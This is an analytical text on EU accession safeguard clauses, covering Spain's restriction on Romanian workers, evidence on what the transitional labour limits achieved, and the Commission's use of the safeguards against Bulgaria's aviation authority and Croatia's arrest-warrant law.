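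The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 11 August 2011* (2011) gives the reasons for the limits on Romanian workers in Spain. Spanish unemployment was 21.0% in June, against 9.4% in the EU as a whole, and youth unemployment was 45.7%. Employment had fallen by 9% between 2008 and 2010, and by 33% in construction. More than 30% of Romanians in Spain were unemployed, yet the country's Romanian population had grown from 388,000 at the start of 2006 to 823,000 at the start of 2010. The Commission thought that further unrestricted arrivals would probably add to the pressure on the labour market.

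The disturbance was clear, but the case for blaming Romanian workers was much weaker. Their number had doubled over four years, three of them before Spain opened its labour market. The Commission's report of November 2011 found that arrivals from Bulgaria and Romania fell after the opening, partly because of the recession. In its decision, the Commission did not claim that Romanians had caused the unemployment, and the safeguard did not require it to. It was enough that Spain had a serious problem and that more arrivals were likely to make it worse. Mediafax's *EC Accepts Spain's Request To Restrict Labor Market Access To Romanian Workers* reports that László Andor, the employment commissioner, said restricting free movement was not, as a rule, the answer to high unemployment. He defended the decision as a response to Spain's very specific situation.

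The Commission let Spain restrict Romanian workers in every occupation and region, although the safeguard refers to "a given region or occupation". It reasoned that the whole labour market was in trouble, and that limits in only some places or trades would push workers into the others. Romanians who had a job in Spain on 12 August 2011, or were registered with its public employment service as looking for one, kept their access to the labour market, as did family members in the same position. Other Romanians had to apply for a work permit before they could seek work, according to Agence Europe's *Spain permitted to restrict free movement of Romanian workers* (2011), although they could still live in Spain or work for themselves. The restrictions did not apply to Bulgarians.

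Spain's permission to restrict workers ran until 31 December 2012. Spain had to send the Commission labour-market statistics every quarter, and the Commission could narrow or withdraw the permission if conditions improved or the restriction went further than necessary. The Commission said it might lift the restriction early for jobs that required a degree.

Spain's unemployment rate had risen to 26.2% by October 2012, and to 55.9% among young people. On 13 December Spain asked to extend its restriction on Romanian workers for another year, and the Commission agreed a week later. The *Commission Decision of 20 December 2012* (2012) records that the number of Romanians in Spain rose by 11,970 in the year to September 2012, compared with 83,975 the year before. The restriction and the lack of jobs may both have contributed to this slowdown.

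The Commission could not let Spain restrict Romanian workers beyond 31 December 2013, because the safeguard was part of the seven-year arrangements and expired with them. The restriction had to end even though the Commission was then forecasting Spanish unemployment of 26.1% for 2014, five percentage points higher than when it first allowed the restriction.

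## What the limits on workers achieved

The limits on workers were meant to reduce arrivals, protect local wages and jobs, give labour markets time to adjust, and make enlargement acceptable to voters. Economists have studied migration and wages in some detail. The effect on voters is much harder to measure, although it may have mattered most to the governments that asked for the limits.

### The Commission's three reviews

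In February 2006 the European Commission reported that it could find no direct link between the limits and the size of migration flows. In Austria, which had limits, citizens of the ten new member states rose from 0.7% of the working-age population in early 2003 to 1.4% in early 2005. Over the same period, they rose from 0.2% to 0.4% in the United Kingdom and stayed at 0.2% in Sweden, neither of which had limits.

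This comparison is weak. Austria borders four of the new member states, so many of their citizens would have looked for work there under any rules. Countries with limits also admitted many workers. Germany issued about 500,000 work permits to citizens of the new member states in 2004. But 95% of these permits carried a time limit or another restriction, and that June only about 100,000 of these workers had stayed long enough to owe social security contributions.

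Two years later the Commission had better figures. The European Commission's *The impact of free movement of workers* (2008) gives the share of each country's population who were citizens of the ten 2004 entrants:

| Old member | Opened to the EU-8 | End of 2003 | End of 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 2004 | 1.0% | 5.8% |
| United Kingdom | 2004 | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Sweden | 2004 | 0.2% | 0.5% |
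| Finland | 2006 | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Denmark | 2009 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Austria | 2011 | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Germany | 2011 | 0.6% | 0.7% |

Ireland and the United Kingdom, which had no limits, gained by far the most people from the new member states. Yet the Commission thought that the limits had little influence on where people went, and that language, the demand for labour and the presence of compatriots mattered more. Its best evidence is that the new members' share of the population grew hardly faster in Sweden, which also had no limits, than in Denmark, which kept them until 2009.

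The European Commission's *Functioning of the Transitional Arrangements on Free Movement of Workers* (2011) reached the same view on Bulgaria and Romania. The number of their citizens living in other member states rose from 1.4 million at the end of 2006 to 2.9 million at the end of 2010. More than 70% of them lived in Italy and Spain, which had both started with limits, while the countries that had opened their labour markets on the first day received few. Italy is a doubtful example, however, because it had required no permits in major sectors since 2007.

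The Commission favoured opening labour markets, although it had proposed the limits itself in 2001. In 2006 it asked governments to consider carefully whether they still needed them, and in 2008 it called the move towards full free movement "a strong political signal". Its figures are still useful, but the number of workers who came to Germany cannot show how many more would have come if Germany had opened its labour market.

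### Countries that opened at different dates

Kahanec, Pytliková and Zimmermann (2014), in *The Free Movement of Workers in an Enlarged European Union*, tried to answer that question by using the different opening dates as a natural experiment. They collected yearly migration from the EU-8, Bulgaria and Romania to 22 destinations between 1995 and 2010, including five countries outside the arrangements, such as Canada and Australia. For each pair of countries, say Poland and Spain, they measured how migration changed once the destination had opened. They then compared this with the change over the same years in destinations that had not. In simplified form, they estimated

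ln(m) = a × OPEN + b × EU + other factors

Here m is the share of the origin country's population that moved to the destination country in a year. OPEN is 1 if migrants could work freely in the destination and 0 if not, and EU is 1 if both countries were members. The EU term is separate because accession let people move as students or self-employed workers even where the limits applied. The other factors include incomes and the number of compatriots already living in the destination.

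Kahanec and colleagues put *a* at 0.277 and *b* at 0.332, and read these as increases of 28% and 33%. Since the equation uses logarithms, the exact conversions are about 32% and 39%. Opening the labour market therefore raised migration by roughly a third, and EU membership raised it by slightly more. As a check, they moved the dates to years before 2004 and found no effects from these invented openings.

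This result is compatible with what happened in Sweden, since a small number increased by a third is still small. It is less certain for Bulgaria and Romania, for which the estimated effect of opening was similar but too imprecise to rule out zero.

Some of the measured increase may reflect people who had migrated earlier. According to the European Commission, up to 40% of the EU-8 workers who registered in the United Kingdom in 2004 may already have been in the country. A person who had been working there illegally could appear in the statistics as a new arrival.

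Using the result to judge whether the limits reduced total migration raises a more serious difficulty. Suppose two countries each receive 100 Polish workers a year. One opens its labour market, and 15 workers go there instead of to the other. The open country now receives 115 workers, 35% more than the closed country's 85, but the total is still 200.

### Diversion

This is called diversion, and there is good evidence that it happened on a large scale. Baas and Brücker (2012), in *The macroeconomic consequences of migration diversion*, calculate that the United Kingdom and Ireland received 18% of net migration from the EU-8 before enlargement and 70% in the four years after it. Austria and Germany received only 18% of the new arrivals, although nearly 60% of EU-8 citizens in the old member states had been living there in 2003. Jdanov, Wisniowski and Zagheni (2024), in *Modeling The Role of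 Freedom of Movement of Workers in Shaping Migration*, combined administrative and survey data from 31 countries and found the same shift among Poles, from Germany to the United Kingdom and elsewhere.

The limits were only part of the reason migrants chose one country over another. In *Labour mobility within the EU*, a Commission-funded study, Fic, Holland and colleagues (2011) find clear evidence of diversion from Germany to the United Kingdom and Ireland. But they warn against exaggerating it, because economic conditions and demography often mattered more. They are not sure that the limits made much difference for Bulgarians and Romanians, many of whom turned from Spain to Italy after 2007. Rising Spanish unemployment explains about half of the fall in Spain's share of these migrants.

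Their figures are also somewhat uncertain, because in most of the countries they checked, surveys counted 20 to 40% fewer migrants from the new member states than population registers did.

Diversion can outlast the limits that caused it, because people tend to go where they already know somebody. A Pole whose cousin moved to Dublin in 2005 had a reason to choose Dublin in 2012, even though Munich was open by then too. Fic and colleagues therefore expected the changed pattern to be permanent.

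It is much less clear that the limits reduced total migration. The number of EU-8 citizens in the old member states grew by about 250,000 a year in the first four years, which is within the range of 200,000 to 300,000 a year that most forecasts had predicted if every country opened at once. Baas and Brücker still presume that the limits kept some people at home, and the forecasts were too rough to rule that out.

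### The British forecast

In 2003 a team led by the economist Christian Dustmann produced a forecast for the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. They expected enlargement to bring a net 5,000 to 13,000 people a year to the United Kingdom. Like the other forecasters, they assumed that all fifteen old members would open their labour markets at the same time, but only three opened theirs in 2004.

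Between May and December 2004, 134,530 people applied to the British registration scheme for workers from the new member states, and another 156,165 applied in the first nine months of 2005. These figures include people who were already in the country and leave out those who left, so they are not fairly comparable with a forecast of net migration. The population shares in the table above make a better comparison. An increase from 0.2% to 1.1% in a country of about 60 million is roughly 540,000 people in four years, or 135,000 a year, which is about ten times the top of the forecast range.

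The assumption about other countries accounts for much of the error but probably not all of it. If the United Kingdom and Ireland had kept their earlier 18% share of 250,000 migrants a year, they would have received 45,000 between them. Even if half had gone to Ireland, the United Kingdom would have received 22,500, still well above the forecast. Dustmann's team also predicted much less migration to the old members as a whole than most other forecasters.

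A government that opened its labour market thus could not know how many people would come until it knew what the others would do. Each government still decided alone, and nobody had to compensate Ireland for taking in workers whom Germany had turned away. Wright's *The regulation of European labour mobility* lists the positions of other member states among the reasons for governments' different choices, along with domestic politics and economic institutions.

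### Wages, jobs and time to adjust

Migration from the new member states had little effect on average wages, so the limits could do little to protect them. A study that the European Commission cited in 2008 estimates that migration from the EU-8 lowered wages in the old member states by 0.08% in the short run, or €1.60 a month for someone who earned €2,000. It also estimates that unemployment rose by 0.04 percentage points, with no lasting effect on either. The estimated short-run wage loss from Bulgarian and Romanian migration is larger, at 0.24% on average and about 0.7% in Spain and Italy, or €14 a month on the same wage. These are averages, and the Commission accepted in 2011 that low-skilled workers might be more affected than others.

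These estimates measure the effect of the people who came, whereas Baas and Brücker asked what difference the limits made. They modelled the German and British economies under two sets of rules. In one, Germany stayed closed and the United Kingdom open until 2011, and in the other both opened in 2004. In the model, closing Germany slightly raised German wages and slightly lowered unemployment, but it also reduced the country's output and the total income of its existing population. The effects on the United Kingdom were the reverse. British output grew more, but wages rose less and unemployment fell less.

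On this account, Germany did protect its workers a little, partly at the expense of British workers, but the result comes from a simulation and depends on assumptions about how wages respond to new workers. Fic and colleagues estimate that the changed pattern of migration will permanently lower potential output by at least 0.1% in Germany, Austria, Belgium and Denmark, and raise it by at least as much in Ireland, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Both the gain to German workers and the loss to the German economy seem to have been small.

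The limits were also meant to give governments time to adjust. At a meeting in September 2005, two governments told the Commission that they needed to keep the limits while they integrated earlier migrants and reformed their economies. But slowing migration to Germany increased it to Ireland, where the share of the population from the new member states nearly sextupled in four years. Fic and colleagues estimate that these arrivals, who were far more numerous than expected, slightly raised Irish unemployment between 2005 and 2007, but that by 2009 unemployment was somewhat lower than it would have been without them.

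When several more countries opened their labour markets in 2006 and 2007, the Commission saw no large new wave of workers. Supporters of the limits could say the delay had worked, and opponents could say it had never been necessary.

Free movement also adjusts partly by itself. Kahanec and colleagues estimate that a rise in a country's unemployment rate from 10% to 11% goes with about 4% less migration to it the following year. Limits can interfere with this adjustment. The Commission suggested in 2011 that some Bulgarians and Romanians who lost their jobs in the recession had stayed where they were because they feared they could not get back in later.

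### Undeclared work, self-employment and wasted skills

Anyone from a new member state could enter the old ones, so the limits controlled employment far more effectively than migration. Some people who could not get a work permit worked without one. Reports from the Netherlands indicated that illegal employment of EU-8 citizens fell after the country opened its labour market in 2007. The British registrations suggest a similar effect.

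Others registered as self-employed or came as posted workers. In 2010 a much higher proportion of Bulgarians and Romanians were self-employed in Germany and the United Kingdom, which restricted employment, than in Spain, which did not at the time, or in Italy, which had exempted major sectors. It is not known how many of them were really employees. The overall numbers were modest, with fewer than 10% of the people who had recently moved for work from the countries that joined in 2004 and 2007 being self-employed in 2007.

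Many migrants also took jobs below their qualifications. In 2005, 22% of citizens of the 2004 entrants who lived in the old member states had higher education, almost the same as the 23% of locals who did. But in 2007 only 12% of recent arrivals from these countries worked as managers, professionals or technicians, compared with 40% of the whole workforce. 31% had elementary jobs such as cleaning and labouring, three times the share in the whole workforce.

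The limits did not cause most of this. Kahanec and colleagues found that migrants from the new member states did less skilled work than locals in every country they compared except Hungary and Slovakia. This was true even in countries that had opened their labour markets on the first day. Poor command of the language and unrecognised diplomas hold people back even where they need no permit.

### Costs to the sending states

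Emigration hurt the economies of some of the new member states. Fic and colleagues estimate that the departures from 2004 to 2009 could permanently reduce potential output by 5 to 10% in Bulgaria, Lithuania and Romania, and by at least 3% in Estonia and Latvia. Output per person fell much less, by between 0.5 and 3% in the worst-affected countries, because there were also fewer people to share it. Money sent home, worth about 3% of national output in Bulgaria and Romania, made up for part of the loss.

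Fic and colleagues attribute about 75% of the migration from the EU-8 to enlargement, and just over half of the migration from Bulgaria and Romania. The evidence is mixed on whether the best-educated people were more likely to leave. Among Bulgarians and Romanians who moved, 14% were highly skilled, compared with 19% of the workforce at home, but Polish, Czech and Hungarian migrants tended to have more education than those who stayed.

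Migration caused all these problems, and limits that kept people at home would have reduced them. Yet almost all the EU-8 governments asked for the limits to end. They pointed out that their citizens had not overwhelmed any country's labour market and that free movement was a basic right of membership. The limits mainly hurt individuals who lost the chance to earn a higher wage abroad, or who worked there illegally to earn it.

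### The consent of voters

The best argument for the limits is political, because they may have been needed to get the treaty ratified. Germany and Austria had asked for seven years of limits, every old member had a veto, and the 2004 enlargement went ahead. If the limits were necessary, admitting ten countries was well worth a loss of 0.1% of German output. The British experience gives this argument some support. The United Kingdom received about ten times as many people as its government had been told to expect, and in 2007 it kept limits on Bulgarians and Romanians. In 2016 it voted to leave the EU after a campaign in which immigration was a leading issue.

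But Ireland received far more people in proportion to its population and is still a member, as is Sweden. The German limits also led some people who would have gone to Germany to go to the United Kingdom instead. If high immigration turned British voters against the EU, the limits may have weakened consent there while helping to win it in Germany. Opponents can add that the limits pushed some work into the shadow economy and did little for wages.

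Comparisons between countries are good evidence that opening a labour market attracted more workers from the EU-8, and that some of these workers would otherwise have gone to other countries. They are much weaker evidence of how the limits affected total migration, because nobody could observe the same enlargement without limits. Migration statistics also cannot show whether Germany would have ratified the treaty without the limits, because that depended on political bargaining in 2001.

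*Labour Migration and EU Enlargement* (van Hees, Milinković and colleagues, 2025) reports that in March 2025 the Dutch government was considering whether to delay labour market access for citizens of future member states, especially those in the Western Balkans. Few workers would come from Montenegro. About 4.1% of Bulgarians and Romanians moved to the old member states in the first three years after accession, and the same rate would mean some 26,000 Montenegrins spread across the whole EU. Limits on so few people would hardly affect Dutch wages, but they might still make the Dutch parliament more likely to approve the accession treaty.

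## The economic, internal-market and justice safeguard clauses

The safeguard that Spain used against Romanian workers in 2011 covered only the free movement of workers. Every Act of Accession since 2003 also contains three broader safeguard clauses. The general economic safeguard helps a sector or region in difficulty, regardless of who caused the problem. The internal-market and justice safeguards apply when a new member has not met its commitments. The Commission decides whether to use each of the three, and generally had three years from accession to do so.

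### Economic hardship

Opening a market can ruin firms that have done nothing wrong. The general economic safeguard let a government ask for protection if it faced difficulties that were "serious and liable to persist" in any sector of the economy, or that could seriously damage the economy of a particular area. The draft *Treaty of Accession* of 2003 contains this wording, as do the Acts for Bulgaria, Romania and Croatia.

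A new member could apply for protection while a weak sector adjusted to the single market, and an old member could apply for protection against one or more of the new ones. Neither had to show that anyone had broken a rule. For example, dairy farmers in Poland or Denmark could qualify if the other country's farmers undercut them.

The Commission could use this clause only if a government asked it to. If the difficulties were serious and the government expressly requested it, an emergency procedure required the Commission to act within five working days of receiving the request and the supporting information, about half the time it was allowed for answering Spain. The measures applied immediately.

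The Commission, not the applicant, chose the measure. The measure could let a government depart from the EU treaties and from the Act itself, for example by temporarily limiting imports or paying a subsidy that EU law would normally forbid. Any exception could go only as far, and last only as long, as strictly necessary. The Commission had to prefer measures that least disturbed the single market, consider the interests of everyone affected and avoid border controls. Unlike the internal-market and justice safeguards, this clause has no provision allowing measures to continue after the three years.

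Noutcheva (2006), in *Bulgaria and Romania's Accession to the EU*, explains why the economic safeguard clause gave the EU no leverage over reform. Governments can do little to prevent the economic difficulties the clause covers, so the threat of protective measures gives them no reason to behave differently. The EU was also worried mostly about political weaknesses in Bulgaria and Romania.

### Broken commitments in the single market

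The internal-market safeguard has two conditions. The new member must have failed to carry out a commitment it made in its accession negotiations, and this failure must seriously disrupt the internal market or create an imminent risk of doing so.

Subotić (2026), in *Towards a New Generation of Safeguard Clauses*, lists relevant promises on the free movement of goods, capital, services and workers, as well as on competition, energy, transport, telecommunications, agriculture, and consumer and health protection.

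The Commission could take "appropriate measures", which the Act does not list, on its own initiative or at the reasoned request of any member state. It had no duty to act and no deadline. Its measures had to be proportionate and disturb the internal market as little as possible, and it had to give priority to any suitable safeguard that EU law already provided for the sector. It could not use the clause for arbitrary discrimination or disguised protection. This limit matters because a government may complain about a neighbour's hygiene standards to protect its own uncompetitive meat industry.

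If its monitoring showed a problem, the Commission could invoke the clause before the new member joined. The measure then took effect on the day of entry, so the new member began without a benefit it would otherwise have had.

The Commission had to adopt a measure within the three-year limit, but the measure could stay in force after that. A ban on an unsafe Polish product adopted in April 2007 could still have applied in 2012 if Poland had still not kept its commitment. If the same fault had come to light in June 2007, the clause would no longer have been available, so the Commission could not have used it against a government that kept its commitments for three years and then abandoned them.

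The Commission had to lift a measure once the new member fulfilled the commitment, and it could relax the measure as the country made progress. Before lifting it, the Commission had to inform the Council and take account of its comments. The clause does not require the Commission to do this before imposing a measure. A declaration attached to the 2003 treaty partly filled this gap. Subotić reports that it committed the Commission to hearing the member states directly affected before applying the internal-market or justice safeguard.

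### Failures of judicial cooperation

EU members recognise many of one another's court decisions without re-examining the case. Under the European Arrest Warrant, for example, a French court will normally hand over a suspect whom a Bulgarian judge wants to put on trial. The French court has to trust that the Bulgarian judge is competent and honest.

The justice safeguard protected the other members when this trust was misplaced. It covered mutual recognition in criminal and civil cases, and applied if a new member had serious shortcomings, or an imminent risk of them, in writing the rules into national law, implementing them or applying them. The Commission did not have to show that the shortcomings had disrupted anything in another country, so in this respect the test was easier to meet than the internal-market test.

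The procedure was otherwise similar. The Commission could act on a member state's reasoned request or on its own initiative, before or after entry, and measures could continue beyond the three years if the shortcomings persisted. But the Commission had to consult the member states before imposing or adapting a measure, although it did not need their consent.

This clause explicitly allowed the Commission to temporarily suspend the relevant rules between the new member and one or more other members. The Commission could therefore have released every member from executing Bulgarian arrest warrants, or only those members whose courts had difficulties. Close judicial cooperation had to continue in other ways.

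In 2006 the clause filled a gap. Noutcheva notes that the EU's institutions otherwise had only "soft instruments" for influencing a member state in this field, because governments had kept most of the power over policing and criminal justice.

### Changes between 2003 and 2011

The 2005 Act, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, repeats the 2003 clauses with hardly any changes. Croatia's Act, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2012), changes more of the text.

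| | 2003 Act | 2005 Act | 2011 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| New members | Ten states, May 2004 | Bulgaria and Romania, January 2007 | Croatia, July 2013 |
| Economic safeguard | Article 37: serious and lasting difficulties in a sector, or a risk of serious decline in an area | Article 36: same | Article 37: same |
| Internal-market safeguard | Article 38: broken commitment that seriously disrupts the internal market, or is about to | Article 37: same | Article 38: also covers threats to the EU's financial interests |
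| Justice safeguard | Article 39: mutual recognition in criminal and civil law | Article 38: same | Article 39: EU acts on borders, asylum, immigration, police and judicial cooperation |
| Start of a measure adopted before entry | Day of entry | Day of entry, or a later date set in the measure | Same as 2005 |
| End of the three-year window | April 2007 | December 2009 | June 2016 |
| Measures after the window | Internal-market and justice measures may continue until the new member cures the fault | Same | Same |

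The reference to the EU's financial interests brought the EU budget within the internal-market safeguard. If Croatia had broken a commitment on financial control and put EU money at risk, the Commission could have acted even if trade between members was normal. Subotić reads the addition as covering misuse of EU funds, weak auditing and refusal to cooperate with the EU's anti-fraud office and public prosecutor. He would also apply the clause to rigged public tenders, because they shut out firms from other member states.

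Croatia's Act of Accession extended the justice safeguard from mutual recognition to the EU's whole area of freedom, security and justice, so a badly guarded border or a failing asylum system could now trigger it. The new wording is narrower in one respect. The earlier Acts covered shortcomings in "any other relevant commitments" on mutual recognition in criminal law, while Croatia's covers only acts adopted by the EU's institutions. It would be hard to apply the clause to a promise that Croatia made in the negotiations but that no such act required.

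### Why the Commission held the power

The safeguard clauses leave the decision to the Commission, which avoids the vetoes that member states have in the accession process. Subotić considers this one of the clauses' main strengths, because a new member could not count on a friendly government to protect it.

Even a qualified majority would have been difficult to obtain after the 2004 enlargement. According to the voting weights in the draft *Treaty of Accession*, the Council needed 88 of its 124 votes to adopt a Commission proposal until the end of October 2004. The fifteen old members had only 87, so they could not have adopted one if all ten new members had opposed it. From November 2004 the old members had 237 of the 321 votes and needed 232, so they could have done without Luxembourg's four votes but not those of any other old member. Each new member knew that it could be the next to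 face a safeguard, which gave them a reason to vote together, though they might not have done so.

Giving the Commission this much discretion was unusual. Subotić quotes the legal scholar Christophe Hillion, who described the clauses as "partly foreign to the usual EU functioning". The old members also gave up some control. A government could send the Commission a reasoned request to act, but if the Commission refused, perhaps to avoid a quarrel with a new member, the clauses gave the Council no vote to overrule it.

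Under the internal-market and justice safeguards, the Commission makes its own finding and the measure can apply at once. This is the main difference from infringement proceedings, where the Commission must first prove the breach to the Court of Justice, and this can take years. The new member can ask the Court to annul a safeguard measure, but it normally stays in force during the case.

An infringement judgment obliges the state to obey the law, whereas a safeguard measure may only protect the other members from the results of disobedience. The Commission can start infringement proceedings just as easily at any point in a state's membership. Noutcheva points out that the EU had other ways to enforce its internal-market rules, such as publishing scoreboards of each member's performance or stopping regional projects that broke the rules on public contracts. The safeguard was mainly useful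 where waiting for these to work would have been dangerous.

Article 7 requires far more agreement than the justice safeguard did. The other heads of state or government must make a unanimous finding, and Parliament must consent by two thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all its members. Under the justice safeguard, the Commission only had to find serious shortcomings in a particular set of rules, or an imminent risk of them. In 2006 Noutcheva thought governments could use Article 7 against Bulgaria or Romania if they had enough political will. Twenty years later, after the cases against Poland and Hungary, Subotić calls it "politically unworkable".

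Unlike Article 7, none of the three safeguard clauses mentions voting rights, and suspending them could hardly be the least disruptive response to a problem in the single market.

### Unspecified measures

The main criticism of the internal-market safeguard is that the Act did not make clear what would happen to a country that broke its commitments. Noutcheva called the clause vaguely defined and its possible penalties unclear. Subotić makes the same criticism of the internal-market and justice safeguards, and argues that the uncertainty made them less effective as deterrents. He wants future Acts to define the conduct that would trigger a measure, such as persistent failure to enforce EU law or misuse of EU funds, and to give at least an indicative list of measures.

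The case for vague wording is that it lets the Commission choose a measure that suits the failure. Nobody drafting an Act in 2003 could have foreseen every way ten countries might fail to keep thousands of commitments. A fixed list of penalties might have contained nothing suitable, or only something so severe that the Commission would have hesitated to use it. A list can also encourage a government to work out whether breaking a commitment is worth the penalty.

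Croatia's Act shows that drafters can specify both the obligations and the consequences of a breach when they know the problem in advance. According to Subotić, Croatia had to privatise and restructure several shipyards, cut their capacity and limit their production. The companies could receive no new rescue or restructuring aid for at least ten years after privatisation. If they received money in breach of these terms, the Commission could order Croatia to recover it with compound interest. The Act gave the Commission a similar power over aid to a steel company.

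The general clauses exist for problems that nobody has identified, so they cannot be as precise as the shipyard terms. An indicative list would still be an improvement, since it would warn governments without binding the Commission. But it would not make the clauses a much stronger deterrent, because governments already know that an internal-market measure must be proportionate and disturb trade as little as possible. This usually means that a government loses little beyond the benefit it has abused. That is enough to keep a dangerous product out of other countries, but it may not deter a government that gains a great deal from breaking the rules.

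### Three invented cases

A hypothetical country joins the EU in January 2007 on the same terms as Bulgaria and Romania. Its government has promised to close forty slaughterhouses that do not meet EU hygiene standards. In spring 2008 twelve of them are still open, and Austrian inspectors find salmonella in meat exported from those twelve.

The internal-market safeguard covers this case because the government has broken a commitment and unsafe meat is crossing borders. The Commission can act at Austria's request or on its own initiative. It would first have to consider whether the EU's ordinary food-safety powers were suitable. If they weren't, it could ban meat from the twelve slaughterhouses, but a ban on all the country's meat would probably be disproportionate. The ban could continue into 2013 if the slaughterhouses were still dirty. If the Act had given them until the end of 2009 to modernise,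 the government would have broken no commitment, and the Commission would need to rely on ordinary food law instead.

In the same year, a steelworks in the new member closes because producers elsewhere in the single market are cheaper. It employed a third of the workers in its town, and local shops and suppliers start to fail. Nobody has broken any rules, so the internal-market safeguard does not apply, but the general economic safeguard does. The government can apply for protection, and if it expressly asks for an urgent decision, the Commission should decide within five working days. The Commission might allow a temporary subsidy for the region.

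A Belgian steel town ruined by imports from the new member could also receive help under the economic safeguard clause, if Belgium applied. If the imports were cheap because the new member was still paying subsidies it had promised to end, Belgium could ask for a measure under the internal-market clause, and the measure could last until the subsidies stopped. Neither clause would have been available if either steelworks had closed in 2011.

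In the third case, the new member's government puts pressure on judges. It moves some to remote courts for ruling against ministers and opens disciplinary proceedings against others. Most of the affected court cases concern local elections, tax and the dismissal of civil servants.

The economic safeguard is irrelevant here. The internal-market safeguard could apply if the government had promised to respect judicial independence and its interference was seriously disrupting the single market, for example because foreign companies could no longer enforce their contracts. Pressure over a local election would not meet this test. The justice safeguard, in its 2005 form, covers the recognition of judgments and warrants between member states. The Commission could use it if the government were also dictating whom the courts sought to arrest abroad, but not if the interference stayed within domestic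 cases.

The terms of Croatia's Act would help only a little. The Commission could act if ministers were pressing judges to drop cases about stolen EU funds and this broke one of the country's commitments. The wider justice safeguard would still apply only if the country fell short in carrying out an EU act on borders, asylum, policing or judicial cooperation. Subotić argues for a broader reading, because manipulated courts endanger cooperation between all the members. On that reading, the Commission could freeze funds or restrict the country's access to Europol, the EU's police agency. But he also thinks the best solution is a new clause covering all EU values, which suggests that the existing text is a doubtful basis for such measures.

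Even if the justice safeguard applied, suspending mutual recognition would protect people in other countries from unfair warrants and judgments but would not give the judges back their posts. It could also make it harder for the new member's honest prosecutors to have a suspect returned from abroad. To defend the judges, the EU would have to rely on Article 7 or, where a specific rule of EU law applied, on infringement proceedings.

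## When the safeguard clauses were used

The Commission invoked the internal-market safeguard against Bulgaria in December 2006 and opened the procedure for the justice safeguard against Croatia in September 2013. Subotić calls past use of the clauses "scarce" and describes no other cases of sanctions, although the Commission also used both clauses as the legal basis for the CVM. Bulgaria and Croatia both gave way, but it is less clear how much the safeguards contributed.

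### Bulgarian airlines

In its accession negotiations, Bulgaria promised to apply all the EU's air transport rules from the day it joined. In May 2005, three weeks after Bulgaria signed the treaty, the EU's European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) inspected the country's civil aviation authority and found serious weaknesses in how the authority certified aircraft and supervised maintenance. That October the Joint Aviation Authorities, a group of European regulators, refused to recognise Bulgarian safety approvals. Bulgaria submitted plans to correct the faults in October and November 2005 and in May 2006, but none of them satisfied EASA.

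On 26 September 2006 the Commission warned Bulgaria that its access to the EU's aviation market might be restricted. When EASA inspected again at the end of November, Bulgaria's aviation authority still had too few staff, and their training was generally inadequate, according to TravelDailyNews' *European Commission invokes safeguard clause against Bulgaria on aviation safety*. The Commission decided on 20 December to invoke the clause and adopted the regulation the next day.

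The European Commission's *Sprostowanie do rozporządzenia Komisji (WE) nr 1962/2006* (2007), the corrected Polish text of Regulation 1962/2006, contains two restrictions that took effect when Bulgaria joined the EU on 1 January 2007. Other members did not have to recognise certificates from the Bulgarian authority, and airlines licensed in Bulgaria did not count as "Community air carriers", the status that gives an airline free access to routes within the EU. A Bulgarian airline could still fly from Sofia to Frankfurt under existing agreements, for example, but it had no automatic right to open a route from Frankfurt to Madrid. Agence Europe's *Sofia partially excluded from internal air market* (2006) notes that Romanian airlines would gain that right on the same day.

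The Commission had found fault with the regulator, not the airlines, and banned none of them. An expert told Agence Europe that some countries with ineffective aviation authorities have some of the safest airlines. But the Commission argued that, without safeguard measures, Bulgarian carriers would compete on EU routes without meeting all the safety requirements their rivals had to meet, and that more flights by them would increase the risk. Because it cited an imminent risk, it did not have to wait for an accident or for a rival to lose business.

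Bulgaria then agreed a new plan with EASA, whose inspectors returned in November 2007. *Commission Regulation (EC) No 875/2008* (2008) records that the authority had increased its airworthiness inspectors from eight to twelve and improved its record-keeping. It had also removed Soviet-designed aircraft from the Bulgarian register, which shrank by nearly half. EASA closed 44 of its 45 findings on airworthiness but raised 12 new ones about continuing supervision. It thought one of these would threaten safety if Bulgaria did not act promptly. After another visit in April 2008, EASA issued a statement closing the findings on 24 April.

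Bulgaria asked the Commission on 15 May to lift the restrictions. The Commission informed the Council on 22 July, the Council agreed two days later, and the Commission repealed the regulation on 8 September. The restrictions had lasted about twenty months, more than four of them after EASA's statement. The Act set no deadline for lifting a measure.

The timing suggests that the safeguard helped. A year and a half of inspections, rejected plans and warnings had not brought the authority up to standard, but it improved greatly in the first year of restrictions. Bulgaria's airlines now had a reason to press their government, because they were losing business opportunities that Romanian airlines had. The transport minister met the airlines on the day of the decision and promised to invite EASA back when Bulgaria was ready, according to the Bulgarian Ministry of Transport's *The Minister of Transport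 Peter Mutafchiev Met Representatives of the Air Companies* (2006). But Bulgaria could hardly have recruited and trained inspectors in the three months between the Commission's warning and entry, so some of the improvement might have come later even without the restrictions.

### Croatia's arrest-warrant law

Croatia wrote the European Arrest Warrant correctly into its law in 2010, and the existing members ratified its accession treaty on that basis. On 28 June 2013, three days before Croatia joined the EU, its parliament amended the law so that it would not surrender anyone for a crime committed before 7 August 2002. The Commission had warned that this would breach EU law. EUobserver reported that Germany wanted Croatia to hand over Josip Perković, a Communist-era security chief accused of involvement in a political murder in Germany.

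Three older members, Austria, France and Italy, were lawfully applying the same kind of limit. When the EU adopted the warrant in 2002, it let each member declare that it would not surrender people for crimes committed before a certain date, and these three had done so. Croatia could have tried to negotiate such an exception in its Act of Accession, but the Act contained none. By 6 September 2013 Croatia had received 121 warrants from other members, 23 of them for crimes committed before the cut-off date.

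| Date in 2013 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 June | Croatia's parliament limits the warrant |
| 1 July | Croatia joins the EU |
| 28 August | The Commission welcomes Croatia's promise to change the law |
| 4 September | Viviane Reding, the EU's justice commissioner, writes again to object to Croatia's timetable |
| 13 September | The other commissioners back the use of Article 39, the justice safeguard |
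| 18 September | The Commission starts consulting the member states on sanctions |
| 25 September | Croatia agrees that the corrected law will apply by 1 January 2014 |

According to tportal (2013), Croatia's justice minister, Orsat Miljenić, said he was surprised by the talk of safeguards because there had been no serious shortcomings and Croatia was executing warrants. By then the dispute was mainly about timing. Croatia wanted the corrected law to take effect on 15 July 2014, but the Commission replied that since Croatia had needed only a few days to break the law, it should not need a year to repair it.

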